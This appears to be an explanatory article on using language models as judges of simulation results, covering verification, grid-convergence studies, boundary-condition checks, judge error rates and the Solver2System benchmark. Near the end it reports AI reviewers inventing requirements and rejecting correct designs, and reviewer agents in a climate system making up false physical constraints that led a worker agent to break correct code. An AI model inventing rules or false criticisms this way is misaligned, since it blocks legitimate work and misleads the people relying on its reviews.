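# Language models as judges of scientific simulation results: checking physical accuracy, numerical accuracy and boundary conditions

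## What is an LLM judge, and what does checking a simulation involve?

A scientific simulation is a calculation of how a physical system behaves, such as how heat spreads through a wall or how air flows around a wing. An LLM judge is a large language model used to assess an output and return a verdict, a score or a critique. Researchers now give these judges the code, numbers or pictures from a simulation and ask whether the result can be trusted. Some of the judges are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video frames as input along with text.

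A simulation can finish without an error message and still give a wrong result, which is called a silent failure. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a substance diffusing through a rectangle, seven units by four, with a round hole in the middle. The simulation runs in MOOSE, an open-source platform that reads the problem from a text file. Five faulty input files each get one thing wrong. One makes the wall of the hole absorb the substance, when nothing should cross it, and another leaves out a source that adds or removes some of the substance. A third uses a uniform diffusion rate, when the rate should vary from place to place. The fourth solves for the steady state instead of following the concentration through time, and the fifth starts from the wrong concentration. All five converge and give a plausible picture, so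 a check of only whether the program ran would accept them all.

### From an equation to a picture

The diffusion problem in that example comes down to one line:

∂c/∂t = ∇·(D∇c) + s

Here c is the concentration, which varies with position and time, D is the diffusivity (how readily the substance spreads) and s is the source. The left side is the rate at which the concentration at a point rises. The right side is what diffusion carries in from the surroundings plus what the source supplies. This is a partial differential equation, or PDE, because it relates rates of change in more than one variable, here time and position. PDEs also describe heat, sound, fluid flow and the stress in a solid.

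A PDE alone has endless solutions. To single one out, the modeller adds an initial condition, which is the state at the start, and boundary conditions, which fix what happens at the edges of the region. The common kinds look like this for a temperature T in a material of conductivity k, where ∂T/∂n is the slope of the temperature in the direction pointing out through the boundary:

- A Dirichlet condition sets the value itself, T = g. One end of a metal bar sits in boiling water.
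- A Neumann condition sets the flow across the boundary, k ∂T/∂n = q. With q = 0 the boundary is perfectly insulated; the wall of the hole in the MOOSE example is of this kind.
- A Robin condition ties the flow to the value, −k ∂T/∂n = h(T − T∞). A hot surface loses heat to air at temperature T∞, and loses it faster the hotter it is.

A computer cannot hold a value for every point of a continuous region, so the program lays a grid, or mesh, over it and replaces the PDE with a large set of algebraic equations for the values on the grid. MOOSE uses the finite-element method for this. Song and colleagues explain that each term of the PDE and each boundary condition corresponds to an object in the input file. The terms and the flow conditions add up to a total called the residual. A solver adjusts the grid values until the residual is close enough to zero, and the log then records convergence.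 Convergence means that the solver has satisfied the equations in the file, but those may differ from the equations the user requested, and the grid may be too coarse to solve them accurately. Finally, a plotting script turns the numbers into a coloured map, a curve or an animation.

Mistakes are easy to make because the software fills in missing settings without warning. If a MOOSE input file doesn't specify a condition for a boundary, the program assumes that nothing flows through it, and if the file gives no starting value, the program uses zero. If a user forgets one of these lines, the simulation still runs but solves a different problem.

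A plot of the result may not reveal an error either. The paper's sample input file describes fluid seeping through porous rock, with a pressure of one million pascals on the left side and zero on the right. The file also needs the rock's permeability divided by the fluid's viscosity, which is 10⁻⁹. If the writer enters the permeability alone, 10⁻¹², the computed flow through the rock is a thousand times too small. The pressure plot stays the same, though, because both end pressures are fixed and the rock is uniform, so the constant cancels out of the equation.

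### Verification, validation and the oracle problem

*Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, defines verification as assessing a computed solution against known solutions, and validation as assessing it against experimental data. The known solutions are exact formulas or very accurate numerical solutions, so verification is primarily a matter of mathematics and doesn't test whether the equations describe the real world. Validation does, which makes it primarily a matter of physics. A simulation of a bridge can pass verification with an error in the sixth decimal place and still fail validation because steel does not behave as the equations assume.

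Song and colleagues point out that both activities assume the input file specifies the equations its author intended. That assumption was reasonable when an engineer wrote the file by hand, but it is much weaker when a language model writes it from a paragraph of English. A result can thus be wrong in its physics, its numerical accuracy or its boundary conditions, and passing one of these checks does not guarantee passing the others.

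Oberkampf and Trucano also criticized their field's habit of plotting computed and measured results on one graph and judging the match by eye, which they called "graphical validation". They thought it inadequate, especially for complex engineered systems, and wanted numbers with error estimates. Their objection, now more than twenty years old, applies at least as well to a VLM looking at a plot as to an engineer.

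Simulations usually can't be checked against the right answer, because nobody has it. Software testers call this the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. It adds that a perfect oracle, the "ground truth", is out of reach in all but the most trivial cases. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a review of the literature, also found that perfect oracles are often unavailable for scientific programs. The nearest thing for a simulation is a reference solution, which is an exact, measured or high-resolution result for the same problem, but people mostly run simulations because they lack one.

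A crash is a partial oracle, since a program that crashes has plainly gone wrong. Metamorphic testing is another, and the 2018 review considered it promising. The tester runs the program twice on related inputs and checks a relation that must hold between the outputs. In the diffusion problem with insulated edges and an initial concentration of zero, for example, doubling the source must double the concentration everywhere. A program that breaks this rule has a fault, but one that obeys it may still have the wrong diffusivity, because the rule holds for any diffusivity. *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (Shende and Camburn, 2026) uses the term "oracle gap" for the remaining problem of code that runs correctly as code but produces incorrect physics. Barr and colleagues note that when automatic checks are not enough, the last resort is a person who knows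 what to expect, and that person's time is expensive.

### What the judge sees and what it returns

LLM judges are an attempt to replace human judges at lower cost. The idea comes from the evaluation of chatbots, where *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. Simulation gives further reasons to use them. Shende and Camburn observe that a new scenario has no precomputed reference to compare against, and their system makes and checks an animation for about $0.20, far less than a physicist's time would cost. AI agents also produce simulations in large numbers. In *AI CFD Scientist*, Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues (2026) describe a system for computational fluid dynamics (CFD) that, on one task, went through 44 rounds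 of proposing a change to a turbulence model, running it and comparing the outcome with reference data.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) adopts a definition of an LLM judge as a model that produces an evaluation in any form, whether a score, a ranking, a choice between two candidates or a written critique. For simulations, it is more useful to distinguish judges by the evidence they receive than by the form of their evaluation, because a judge cannot find a fault that leaves no trace in its evidence.

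Some judges read the input file. *MOOSEnger* (2026), an agent framework for MOOSE, includes one that compares the finished file with the original request and returns pass or fail with an explanation. This judge checks only whether the file expresses the requested problem. Separate tests check whether the file runs and how large the numerical error is, so a file can pass the judge and then fail in the solver.

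Other models read the solver's log. The reviewer agent in *Foam-Agent 2.0* (2025) receives the case files and error messages from OpenFOAM, a widely used fluid-dynamics package, and proposes corrections. *IteraSim RAG* (2026) describes a similar reviewer that repaired two broken cases within its limit of ten cycles. In one, a settings file lacked an entry, and the log showed where. In the other, the mesh definition was faulty and no log existed at the point of failure, so the reviewer had to inspect the mesh file and run a mesh-checking tool. Both faults stopped the run, so neither was a silent failure. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) found that agents dealt well with errors that produced messages, but people remained essential for those that did not.

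A judge can also receive numbers. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave models four views of one system: the solver code, the equations with their initial and boundary conditions, a description in words, and a table of computed values at ten times. The model had to decide whether the four agreed and, if not, which one differed. In a separate task, the model read only the code, then gave a yes-or-no answer on physical validity and a score from 0 to 10. It could then take up to six actions, such as modifying the simulator or running a diagnostic on its output, before revising its answer.

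Some judges examine images of the simulation results, which can reveal errors that the log doesn't show. Somasekharan and colleagues describe a simulation of flow over a step that converges cleanly, but the script that extracts the point where the flow rejoins the wall returns a value with the wrong sign. The error doesn't appear in the log but is obvious in a plot of friction along the wall. Their system calls a vision-language model (VLM) twice, once to check that the figures are readable and once to check that they show the expected flow features and fit the request. If the VLM rejects a case, the system reruns it with revised instructions. Shende and Camburn's judge receives eight frames taken at equal intervals from an animation and marks each criterion as pass, fail or uncertain, with a confidence score.

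Judges also get different amounts of information, which makes results hard to compare. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of finite-element programming, three judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) explained how a coding agent had worked. They received the agent's whole record of work, the reference implementation and the benchmark results, and returned category labels, a short rationale for each and a flag for uncertainty. The judges in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) saw no reference answers. They had to give a verdict on a simulator's answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 that it was exactly right, and a one-line reason. A garbled or refused reply counted as not accepting the answer.

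Once the evidence is fixed, the designer still has to choose the format of the verdict. The judge can write a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all, and a single call can cover one criterion or many. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a common arrangement for open-ended tasks, in which each call covers one criterion and the judge writes a critique followed by true or false.

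A tool called a "judge" may not be an LLM judge. The "Judge Agent" in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) applies deterministic verification rules that stay the same whichever language model the rest of the system uses. It is therefore a fixed check, a programmed test that involves no language model and gives the same verdict for the same input.

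### Measuring a judge

A judge that accepts or rejects results can make two kinds of error. It can accept a faulty result, which *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls a miss, or reject a sound one, which it calls a false alarm. The detection rate, d, is the share of faulty results that the judge flags, so the miss rate is 1 − d. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound results that it flags. To measure these rates, researchers need results they already know to be faulty or sound, so they often plant a fault in a working simulation, such as a flipped sign or a deleted term, and check whether the judge flags the result.

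Someone who relies on a judge wants to know a third quantity: of the results it accepted, how many are faulty anyway? Let p be the share of faulty results before judging. Faulty results that slip through make up p(1 − d) of the total. Sound results that the judge accepts make up (1 − p)(1 − f). The share of faults among accepted results is therefore

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If half of all results are faulty, and the judge has a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the share of accepted results that are faulty is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45), or 10 per cent. If only one result in ten is faulty, the same judge's accepted results are about 1 per cent faulty, but half of its alarms are false. If nine in ten are faulty, half of the results it accepts are faulty. The reliability of an approval therefore depends on how often the person or program that produced the simulations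 gets them wrong.

A detection rate is of little use without the false-alarm rate. When d equals f, the formula returns p, which means that the cases the judge passes are as likely to be faulty as the cases it was given. The eight open-weight models that Berman and colleagues tested in 2026 reported a disagreement in 63 per cent of cases with corrupted code and in 47 per cent of cases with nothing wrong. If half the cases were faulty to begin with, 41 per cent of those that passed a filter with these rates would still be faulty.

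The formula applies to a single check. Many systems rerun a rejected case until the judge accepts it, and each rerun that leaves the fault in place is another chance for the judge to miss it. If the verdicts were independent, a fault that the judge catches nine times in ten would have a 65 per cent chance of getting through within ten attempts. Real verdicts on the same fault are surely correlated, so the true figure will differ, but the added risk from reruns is still worrying.

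The two rates also distort any score a judge gives. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw share of approvals overstates quality when true quality is low and understates it when true quality is high. They revive a correction from medical screening. In the symbols used here, if the judge accepts a share A of all results, the estimated share of sound ones is (A − (1 − d)) / (d − f). If a judge with d = 0.7 and f = 0.1 approves 60 per cent of a batch, the estimated share of sound results is only 50 per cent. Estimating d and f requires cases that people have labelled. In one of their examples, it took about 200 labelled cases to make the 95 per cent confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) accordingly recommends that reports include measures of judge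 quality and confidence intervals.

When there are no certain labels, researchers compare the judge with human experts and often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for the agreement expected by chance: κ = (a − e) / (1 − e). Here a is the observed share of matching verdicts, and e is the share expected if each rater gave verdicts at random but kept the same overall acceptance rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The correction matters a lot when most results are sound. Suppose an expert and a model each accept 90 of 100 simulations, and their verdicts match on 82. Random verdicts at the same acceptance rates would also be expected to match on 82 (81 joint acceptances and one joint rejection), so kappa is zero.

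A sensible standard for kappa, or any measure of agreement, is how well the experts agree among themselves. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) applied this standard by having five domain experts relabel a sample of its judges' decisions without seeing the judges' labels. Agreement between judge and expert fell within the range of agreement among the experts. Agreement is still weaker than correctness, because two raters can miss the same error. For example, an expert and a VLM who both saw only the pressure map of the porous rock would both accept it, and their agreement would count as a success.

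## What do physical accuracy, numerical accuracy and boundary-condition consistency each require?

Consider a thin rod, one unit long, that generates heat along its length, most strongly in the middle. Ice baths hold both ends at temperature zero. Once the temperature u stops changing, it obeys

−k u″ = π² sin(πx) for x between 0 and 1, with u(0) = u(1) = 0

u″ is the second derivative of u with respect to position x, and k is the conductivity, which is 1 in these scaled units. The exact solution is u = sin(πx), which rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0.

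Those lines are most of a specification, a statement of the problem the user wants solved. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* uses a format with six parts: the domain, the equations, the boundary conditions, the initial conditions, the quantities to compute and the tolerance. The rod needs no initial condition because nothing changes with time. Suppose the quantity to compute is the midpoint temperature and the tolerance is 1 per cent.

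A program can miss that target because its grid is too coarse, it treats one end of the rod wrongly, or it uses the wrong conductivity. All three would be silent failures. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of MOOSE simulations built with a language model's help, notes that a newcomer has to get the equations, discretization scheme, solver settings and boundary-condition types right all at once.

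### Numerical accuracy

*Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) ranks four ways of checking a simulation code. The weakest is expert judgment of whether the output looks correct. The second measures the error against a known solution, and the third checks that the error shrinks on finer grids. The strictest checks that the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts.

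The rod shows how that test works. Divide it into equal intervals of width h and replace u″ at each grid point with a central difference, (left value − 2 × middle value + right value) / h². Solving the resulting equations gives these midpoint temperatures:

| Intervals | Midpoint temperature | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0530 | 5.3% |
| 8 | 1.0130 | 1.3% |
| 16 | 1.0032 | 0.3% |

The solver converges on all three grids, but only the finest meets the 1 per cent tolerance. The remaining error is discretization error, which comes from replacing a continuous rod with a few points. A solver that stops too early adds iterative error. The residual in the log is a guide to iterative error but doesn't give its size. *Verification*, an encyclopedia entry by Roy, describes flow through a packed bed of spheres where the residuals had to fall to about a millionth of their starting level before the pressure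 gradient was within 0.01 per cent of its final value.

Each time the number of intervals doubles, the error falls by a factor of about four. In general the error is roughly C hᵖ, where C is a constant and p is the order of convergence. Central differences have a theoretical order of 2. With the exact solution in hand, two grids are enough to measure the order:

p = ln(coarse error / fine error) / ln r

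Here r is the ratio of the grid spacings, which is 2 for the rod. The first two grids give 2.03 and the last two give 2.01.

Without an exact solution, the analyst runs a third grid and uses differences between runs in place of errors. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the midpoint values on the fine, medium and coarse grids, then

p = ln[(u₃ − u₂) / (u₂ − u₁)] / ln r

To five decimal places, the differences are 0.04008 and 0.00973. Their ratio is 4.12, so the observed order is 2.04, close to the theoretical 2.

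Richardson extrapolation uses this order to estimate the value on an infinitely fine grid:

u ≈ u₁ + (u₁ − u₂) / (rᵖ − 1) = 1.00322 − 0.00973 / 3.12 = 1.0001

The estimate is off by 0.01 per cent, although the best of the three runs was off by 0.3 per cent.

People often report just the difference between two grids as the error, and Roy shows how badly that can mislead. If two runs differ by 5 per cent, a third-order scheme on grids that differ by a factor of two has an estimated error of 0.71 per cent. A first-order scheme with a factor of 1.5 has an estimated error of 9.1 per cent. The grid convergence index (GCI), which *Perspective* proposed in 1994, corrects for the order and the refinement ratio and adds a safety factor F:

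GCI = F × |(u₂ − u₁) / u₁| / (rᵖ − 1)

The safety factor F widens the band because the exact value is as likely to lie beyond the Richardson estimate as short of it, so a band with F = 1 would contain the exact value only about half the time. F is usually 1.25 with three grids and 3 with two. For the rod, the index is 0.39 per cent and the true error is 0.32 per cent, so the band contains the exact value.

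All of this assumes grids fine enough for the leading error term to dominate, which specialists call the asymptotic range. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, uses the air pressure recovered by an engine inlet as its example and finds an order of 1.79, where theory predicts 2. It attributes the difference to stretched grids, shocks and turbulence modelling, among other things. It then divides the index from the two coarser grids by the index from the two finer ones, allowing for the order, and concludes from the resulting ratio of 1.002 that the runs are well within the asymptotic range. But when the order p is calculated from the same three runs, that ratio reduces algebraically to u₁/u₂, which is close to 1 whenever two successive answers are similar. The gap between 1.79 and 2 is therefore better evidence of whether the runs are in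 the asymptotic range.

Reaching the asymptotic range can take a lot of computation. Lockard, a NASA researcher, cites a 1998 review which found that steady viscous-flow problems often need grids fine enough to bring errors as low as 0.1 per cent before the expected order appears. Someone who needs an answer to within 5 per cent may therefore never use a grid fine enough for the test. Phillips and Roy (2014) warn that Richardson extrapolation is accurate only on sufficiently fine grids.

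### Manufactured solutions

Textbooks have exact solutions for only a few simple problems, so specialists test their codes by choosing a solution first and building a problem to match it. *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification* (Roache, 2019) describes the procedure. The tester substitutes the chosen solution into the equation and adds whatever is left over as a source term. The chosen solution is then the exact solution of the modified problem, and its values at the boundary supply the boundary conditions.

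The rod problem is a manufactured one. Its heat source, π² sin(πx), comes from choosing sin(πx) as the solution, differentiating it twice and changing the sign. The same method works for equations that nobody can solve directly, and the chosen solution needn't be physically realistic. The tester then runs the code on several grids and compares the observed order with the theoretical one, which depends on the scheme. *Implicit-adjoint finite-volume topology optimization of two-dimensional conjugate heat transfer* (2026) reports an order of 2.00 for heat conduction and 0.81 for heat carried by a moving fluid, and accepts both because its method for the second is only first-order.

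The test is very sensitive. Roache notes that a first-order formula at a single boundary point can lower the order of the whole solution, even when it hardly changes the size of the error. *A high-performance elliptic solver for plasma boundary turbulence codes* (2025) reports a similar effect in a solver that was second-order with fixed values at both boundaries but only first-order with a fixed slope at the inner one. The paper attributes the loss to a cruder formula for the flow across that boundary. The NPARC tutorial states that boundary formulas can be one order less accurate than the interior without lowering the overall order, but this is evidently not always true.

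*Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, used blind tests to find out which coding mistakes the method detects. The method is best at detecting mistakes that change the order of accuracy. Roache lists some problems it can't detect, such as code that is correct but slow, or an artificial outer boundary too close to the object under study. Like any code verification, it also doesn't check whether the next input file contains the right equations and coefficients.

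*MOOSEnger* uses manufactured solutions to test input files written by a language model. Each of ten prompts supplies the solution and the source term, and a file passes the numerical test if its error on one grid is at most 0.1. This threshold can miss mistakes. For steady diffusion on a unit square, the solution is sin(πx) sin(πy), whose root-mean-square size is only 0.5, so a file with a diffusivity of 1.2 instead of 1 would give an error of about 0.08 and pass. The actual file's error was 0.00016, so it contained no such mistake. The developers plan to add grid-refinement studies.

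### Boundary-condition consistency

Suppose the input file insulates the right end of the rod instead of holding it at zero. Leaving out one line can cause this in MOOSE, because the default boundary condition is zero flux. Other finite-element programs share this default. *Boundary Condition Specifications*, in the Goma software manual, calls zero flux "a convenient default", and a forum answer in *Default boundary conditions for this heat equation* confirms that FEniCS uses it too.

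The solution becomes u = sin(πx) + πx. It is smooth and satisfies the heat equation exactly, because adding πx doesn't change the second derivative. But the temperature now rises along the whole rod to π, about 3.14, at the right end.

This result looks excellent in a grid-convergence study. If the program insulates the end by setting the last two grid values equal, the midpoint temperatures on the three grids are 2.5422, 2.5635 and 2.5690. The observed order is 1.96, and Richardson extrapolation gives 2.5708, which matches the exact midpoint value for the insulated rod, 1 + π/2. The grid convergence index is 0.09 per cent, about a quarter of its value for the correct rod, even though the midpoint temperature is more than two and a half times what it should be. The index measures the distance to the exact solution of the problem the program solves, which here has the wrong boundary condition.

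(The rod would also be a poor test of the insulation formula. Setting two values equal is normally only first-order accurate, but its main error is proportional to u″, which happens to be zero at that end. Roy recommends manufactured solutions whose derivatives do not vanish for this reason.)

Boundary-condition consistency requires checking both that the result satisfies the specified condition and that the file imposes the right kind of condition. A reader can check the first from the value at the rod's right end, which should be 0 but is 3.14. The result may not reveal whether the kind of condition is right, because, as Roache points out, different kinds can produce the same solution. For example, the rod's solution is sin(πx) whether the right end is held at zero or heat is drawn out of it at a fixed rate of π. If the heat source is then doubled, the solution peaks at 2 with the first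 condition and at about 3.83 with the second. A file that used the second condition by mistake would therefore look right for the original source but give a badly wrong answer for a stronger one.

The dependable check is therefore to read the input file and compare the boundary condition on each edge with the specification. Roy covers this step in only a few lines, under "verification of input data", suggesting that analysts archive the input file so they can later confirm it was the correct one. The specification itself may also need checking. In the *Judge Agent* paper, a language model writes the specification, and the paper acknowledges that its error bounds hold only if that specification is correct. References written by people can be wrong too. Song and colleagues revised 34 of the reference files in their own benchmark because 38 reaction terms had the wrong sign, so that a term meant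 to produce a substance would consume it, or the reverse.

### Physical accuracy

Suppose the boundary conditions are restored, but the file has k = 1.1 instead of 1. The solution is then sin(πx)/1.1, the same arch with a peak of 0.909. Most plotting programs scale the vertical axis to fit the data, so the two plots differ only in their axis labels. To spot the error, a reader has to check the labels and know that the peak should be 1.

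The observed order and the grid convergence index can't reveal the wrong conductivity, because it divides every value by 1.1, which leaves both unchanged. Comparing a single run with a reference value can even favour the faulty file. On the grid with four intervals, the wrong conductivity gives a midpoint temperature of 0.957, which is 4.3 per cent too low, while the right conductivity gives one that is 5.3 per cent too high. The faulty file looks more accurate because its conductivity error and grid error partly cancel. Refining the grid reduces the grid error, so with 16 intervals the faulty file's answer drops to 0.912.

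The faulty curve violates no physical law. Heat flows from hot to cold, the temperature is symmetric, and it never falls below that of the ice baths. The curve would be correct for a rod made of a slightly better conductor. Physical plausibility checks can rule out results that are impossible whatever the rod is made of, such as a cold spot in the middle, but physical accuracy also requires the result to match the behaviour of the specified rod, so the judge needs the specified conductivity.

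A result that matches the specification still needs validation, which for the rod means comparing it with measurements of a real one. Suppose the real rod also loses heat through its sides, at a rate equal to its temperature in these units. The equation becomes −u″ + u = π² sin(πx), whose solution is again an arch, with a peak of π²/(π² + 1), or 0.908. A simulation that follows the specification perfectly would then be 10 per cent too hot, while the one with the mistaken conductivity, at 0.909, would match the measured peak almost exactly.

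An engineer who compared only peak temperatures would keep the wrong file. Measuring the heat leaving the ends would reveal the mistake, because 2.85 units leave each end of the real rod, compared with 3.14 in the simulation. Agreement with an experiment is stronger evidence when different mistakes would affect the compared quantities differently.

### What a conservation check can miss

Conservation is an attractive test for an automatic judge because it needs no reference solution. In a steady state, the heat leaving the rod must equal the heat generated inside it. The NPARC Alliance puts such checks first when verifying a code, before comparisons with highly accurate solutions. Here is the heat budget for the correct rod and the three faulty results:

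| Case | Heat generated | Out of left end | Out of right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, exact solution | 6.283 | 3.142 | 3.142 |
| Right end insulated | 6.283 | 6.283 | 0 |
| Conductivity 1.1 | 6.283 | 3.142 | 3.142 |
| Correct file, 4 intervals | 5.957 | 2.978 | 2.978 |

The heat budget balances in every row. Integrating the heat equation along the rod shows that the difference between the heat flows at the two ends equals the total source, whatever the conductivity and end conditions. Insulating one end sends all the heat out of the other. Raising the conductivity reduces the temperature slope just enough to keep the heat flow the same.

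The last row balances for another reason. For this rod, central differences give the same equations as a finite-volume method, which divides the region into cells and balances what enters and leaves each one. According to CFD Online, a fluid dynamics reference site, such methods balance exactly even on a coarse grid. With four intervals, the program samples the heat source at only three interior points and underestimates the total by 5 per cent, but it accounts for all the heat it has counted.

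A failed balance is still useful evidence, because it can reveal a flow that leaves one cell and never reaches the next, or a solver that stopped too early. A successful balance reveals none of the rod's three faults unless the checker also uses information from the specification. For example, if the checker calculates the outflow with the specified conductivity of 1 instead of the file's 1.1, it gets 5.712, and the budget is 9 per cent short. The specified rod is also symmetric, so equal amounts of heat should leave its two ends, and the insulated rod fails that test.

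The table shows what settles each criterion and where that evidence can come from. Later sections examine how well models use it.

| Criterion | What settles it | Can a plot supply it? | Can the code or input file supply it? | Can a further run supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical accuracy | Comparing the equations and coefficients with the specification, and the results with measurements | Partly. It can show impossible behaviour, or a wrong size if the axis has labels and the reader knows the right value | Partly. It shows a wrong equation or coefficient, but not whether the specified equations suit the real object | Partly. Adding a neglected effect, such as heat loss through the sides, shows how much it matters |
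| Numerical accuracy | An exact solution, or a grid-convergence study in the asymptotic range | Rarely. It may show jagged curves, but a smooth curve can be inaccurate | Partly. It gives the scheme and the grid, but not usually the size of the error | Yes, with at least two finer or coarser grids |
| Boundary-condition consistency | Comparing the condition at each edge with the specification, then checking that the result satisfies it | Partly. It can show a wrong value or slope at an edge, but not always the kind of condition | Yes for the condition imposed, if the judge also has the specification | Partly. Changing the source can separate two kinds of condition, but refining the grid cannot |

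## Can a model tell from the code that a simulation is physically wrong?

The rod simulation with a conductivity of 1.1 is a sound program for a slightly better conductor, so nobody could fault it from the code alone. A reader could spot a flipped sign in the heat equation, because it makes heat flow from cold places to hot ones, which doesn't happen in any rod. Berman and colleagues built Solver2System, a dataset released in November 2026, to test how well models spot faults like the flipped sign.

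### The solvers and their faulty twins

The dataset starts from 32 Python solvers, eight each for the heat equation, the wave equation, Burgers' equation and the Navier–Stokes equations. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of a viscous fluid, and Burgers' equation is a simplified version of them in which waves steepen into shocks. Half the solvers come from open-source code, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the other half. The solvers average 58 lines.

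Berman and colleagues gave every solver a faulty twin by flipping a sign, adding a spurious term or disabling a numerical operation. All the twins run without an error message, but many of the faults have drastic effects. A common way to step the heat equation forward in time, for example, is

new uᵢ = uᵢ + r(uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁)

where uᵢ is the temperature at grid point i, and r combines the diffusivity, the time step and the grid spacing. The bracket is negative where a point is hotter than the average of its neighbours, so hot points cool. Now suppose that r is 0.25 and that rounding errors leave a tiny zigzag in the temperatures, +e, −e, +e and so on. At each peak the bracket equals −4e, and the zigzag disappears in one step. If the plus sign before r becomes a minus, the zigzag doubles at every step instead. A rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ then grows to the size of the solution in about 53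 steps, and after about 1,100 the numbers are too large for the computer to store.

The faulty solvers in the dataset produce unbounded growth, false oscillations or NaN ("not a number", the marker a computer stores when arithmetic fails). These failures are silent only in that the program raises no error. Anyone who looked at the output would notice many of them immediately.

Each solver and each twin comes in four versions, for a total of 32 × 2 × 4 = 256 scripts. The first version keeps the original comments, and the second has none. The third has misleading comments, copied automatically from a solver for a different equation and a different numerical method. The fourth has no comments and uses meaningless names, such as foobar1 for a variable. All four versions of a program compute the same thing, so a judge that followed the computation would give them the same verdict.

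### Comparing the code with other views of the system

The first task is the four-way comparison of code, equations, description and computed values (which the paper calls the trajectory). The researchers tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: six based on Alibaba's Qwen family, one Nemotron and one GLM. Seven have between 27 and 32 billion parameters, which is small by late-2026 standards. Each model judged 1,024 items three times.

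These models flagged 63 per cent of the faulty programs, but also 47 per cent of the correct ones. If they filtered a batch in which half the programs were faulty, about 41 per cent of those that passed would still be faulty. If one program in ten were faulty, the share would fall only to 7 per cent. The models detected all other kinds of corruption more often.

The models found the same faults much more easily in the output. When the code was sound but the trajectory came from the faulty version, they reported a disagreement on 88 per cent of items. With that detection rate and the same false-alarm rate, the 41 per cent would fall to 18 per cent. Berman and colleagues suggest that the models pick up cues such as numbers that grow without bound. Altered equations were also easier to detect than altered code, perhaps because the models have memorized the standard equations, while solvers are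 written in many styles.

The model must detect a conflict between the views and also name the one that is wrong. The models wrongly named the trajectory on 21 per cent of items when the code was faulty, 15 per cent when the description was wrong and 8 per cent when the equations were wrong. They wrongly named the other correct views on only 1 to 9 per cent of items. Six of the eight models made this mistake more often with the trajectory than with any other view. This may be because the trajectory table gave no units, grid spacing or time step, so the models had little to check it against. When the code is faulty, a user who trusted this answer would discard correct numbers and keep the faulty program.

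With meaningless names in the code, the models were 4.0 percentage points worse overall at finding the view that didn't match the others. When the code was sound, the drop was 7.9 points if the trajectory came from the faulty solver and 6.4 points if the equations were wrong. There was no clear drop when the code itself was faulty. The models also became more likely to report that all four views agreed. They had apparently been using names in the code to infer what the other views should contain.

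Across successive Qwen generations of similar size, the models got better at identifying which view was wrong once they had detected a conflict, but their false-alarm rate on consistent items did not fall.

Models that review ordinary software have the same weakness. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other models often rejected correct programs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of correct and buggy circuit designs, shown one design at a time, and found 5.5 wrongly rejected designs for every missed bug. Some models misapplied the rules of the hardware language, and others invented requirements that were not in the specification. But the false alarm rate varied widely between models, from 2 to 59 per cent of the correct designs, and Claude Haiku 5.5, at the low end, still missed only 3.5 per cent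 of the bugs.

A false alarm does more damage when another program acts on it. *CMIP-Forge* (2026) describes a climate-analysis system in which reviewer agents check a worker agent's code. The reviewers sometimes made up plausible but false physical constraints. When two of them made the same false criticism, the worker deferred to them and introduced errors into correct code.

### Letting the judge run the code

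In the second task, which provides only the code, Berman and colleagues gave all 256 scripts to two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025 and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 2026. They ran Gemini 2.5 with reasoning off and on, and Gemini 3.7 with reasoning set to low and high. After giving a first verdict from reading the code alone, the model could use its six actions to run tests, which returned printed text and numbers but no images.

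Running the code most helped the models that were least accurate from reading alone. Gemini 2.5 with reasoning off gained 9.3 percentage points in accuracy. Gemini 3.7 at its high setting, already 93 per cent accurate from reading alone, gained 1.9 points. It averaged 2.4 actions, against 4.2 for Gemini 2.5 with reasoning on, and tended to run targeted tests rather than repeatedly rewrite the simulator.

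All four settings ended up rejecting between 120 and 124 of the 128 faulty scripts, a detection rate of 94 to 97 per cent. The larger differences between them must therefore come from how they judged sound scripts. The published figures imply that Gemini 3.7 at its high setting rejected about 7 per cent of sound scripts. If half of all scripts were faulty, only about 3 per cent of those it accepted would be faulty, compared with 41 per cent for the open-weight models in the first task. The tasks and the models both differ, so the improvement may not come from running code, and Gemini 3.7 had reached most of its accuracy before it ran anything.

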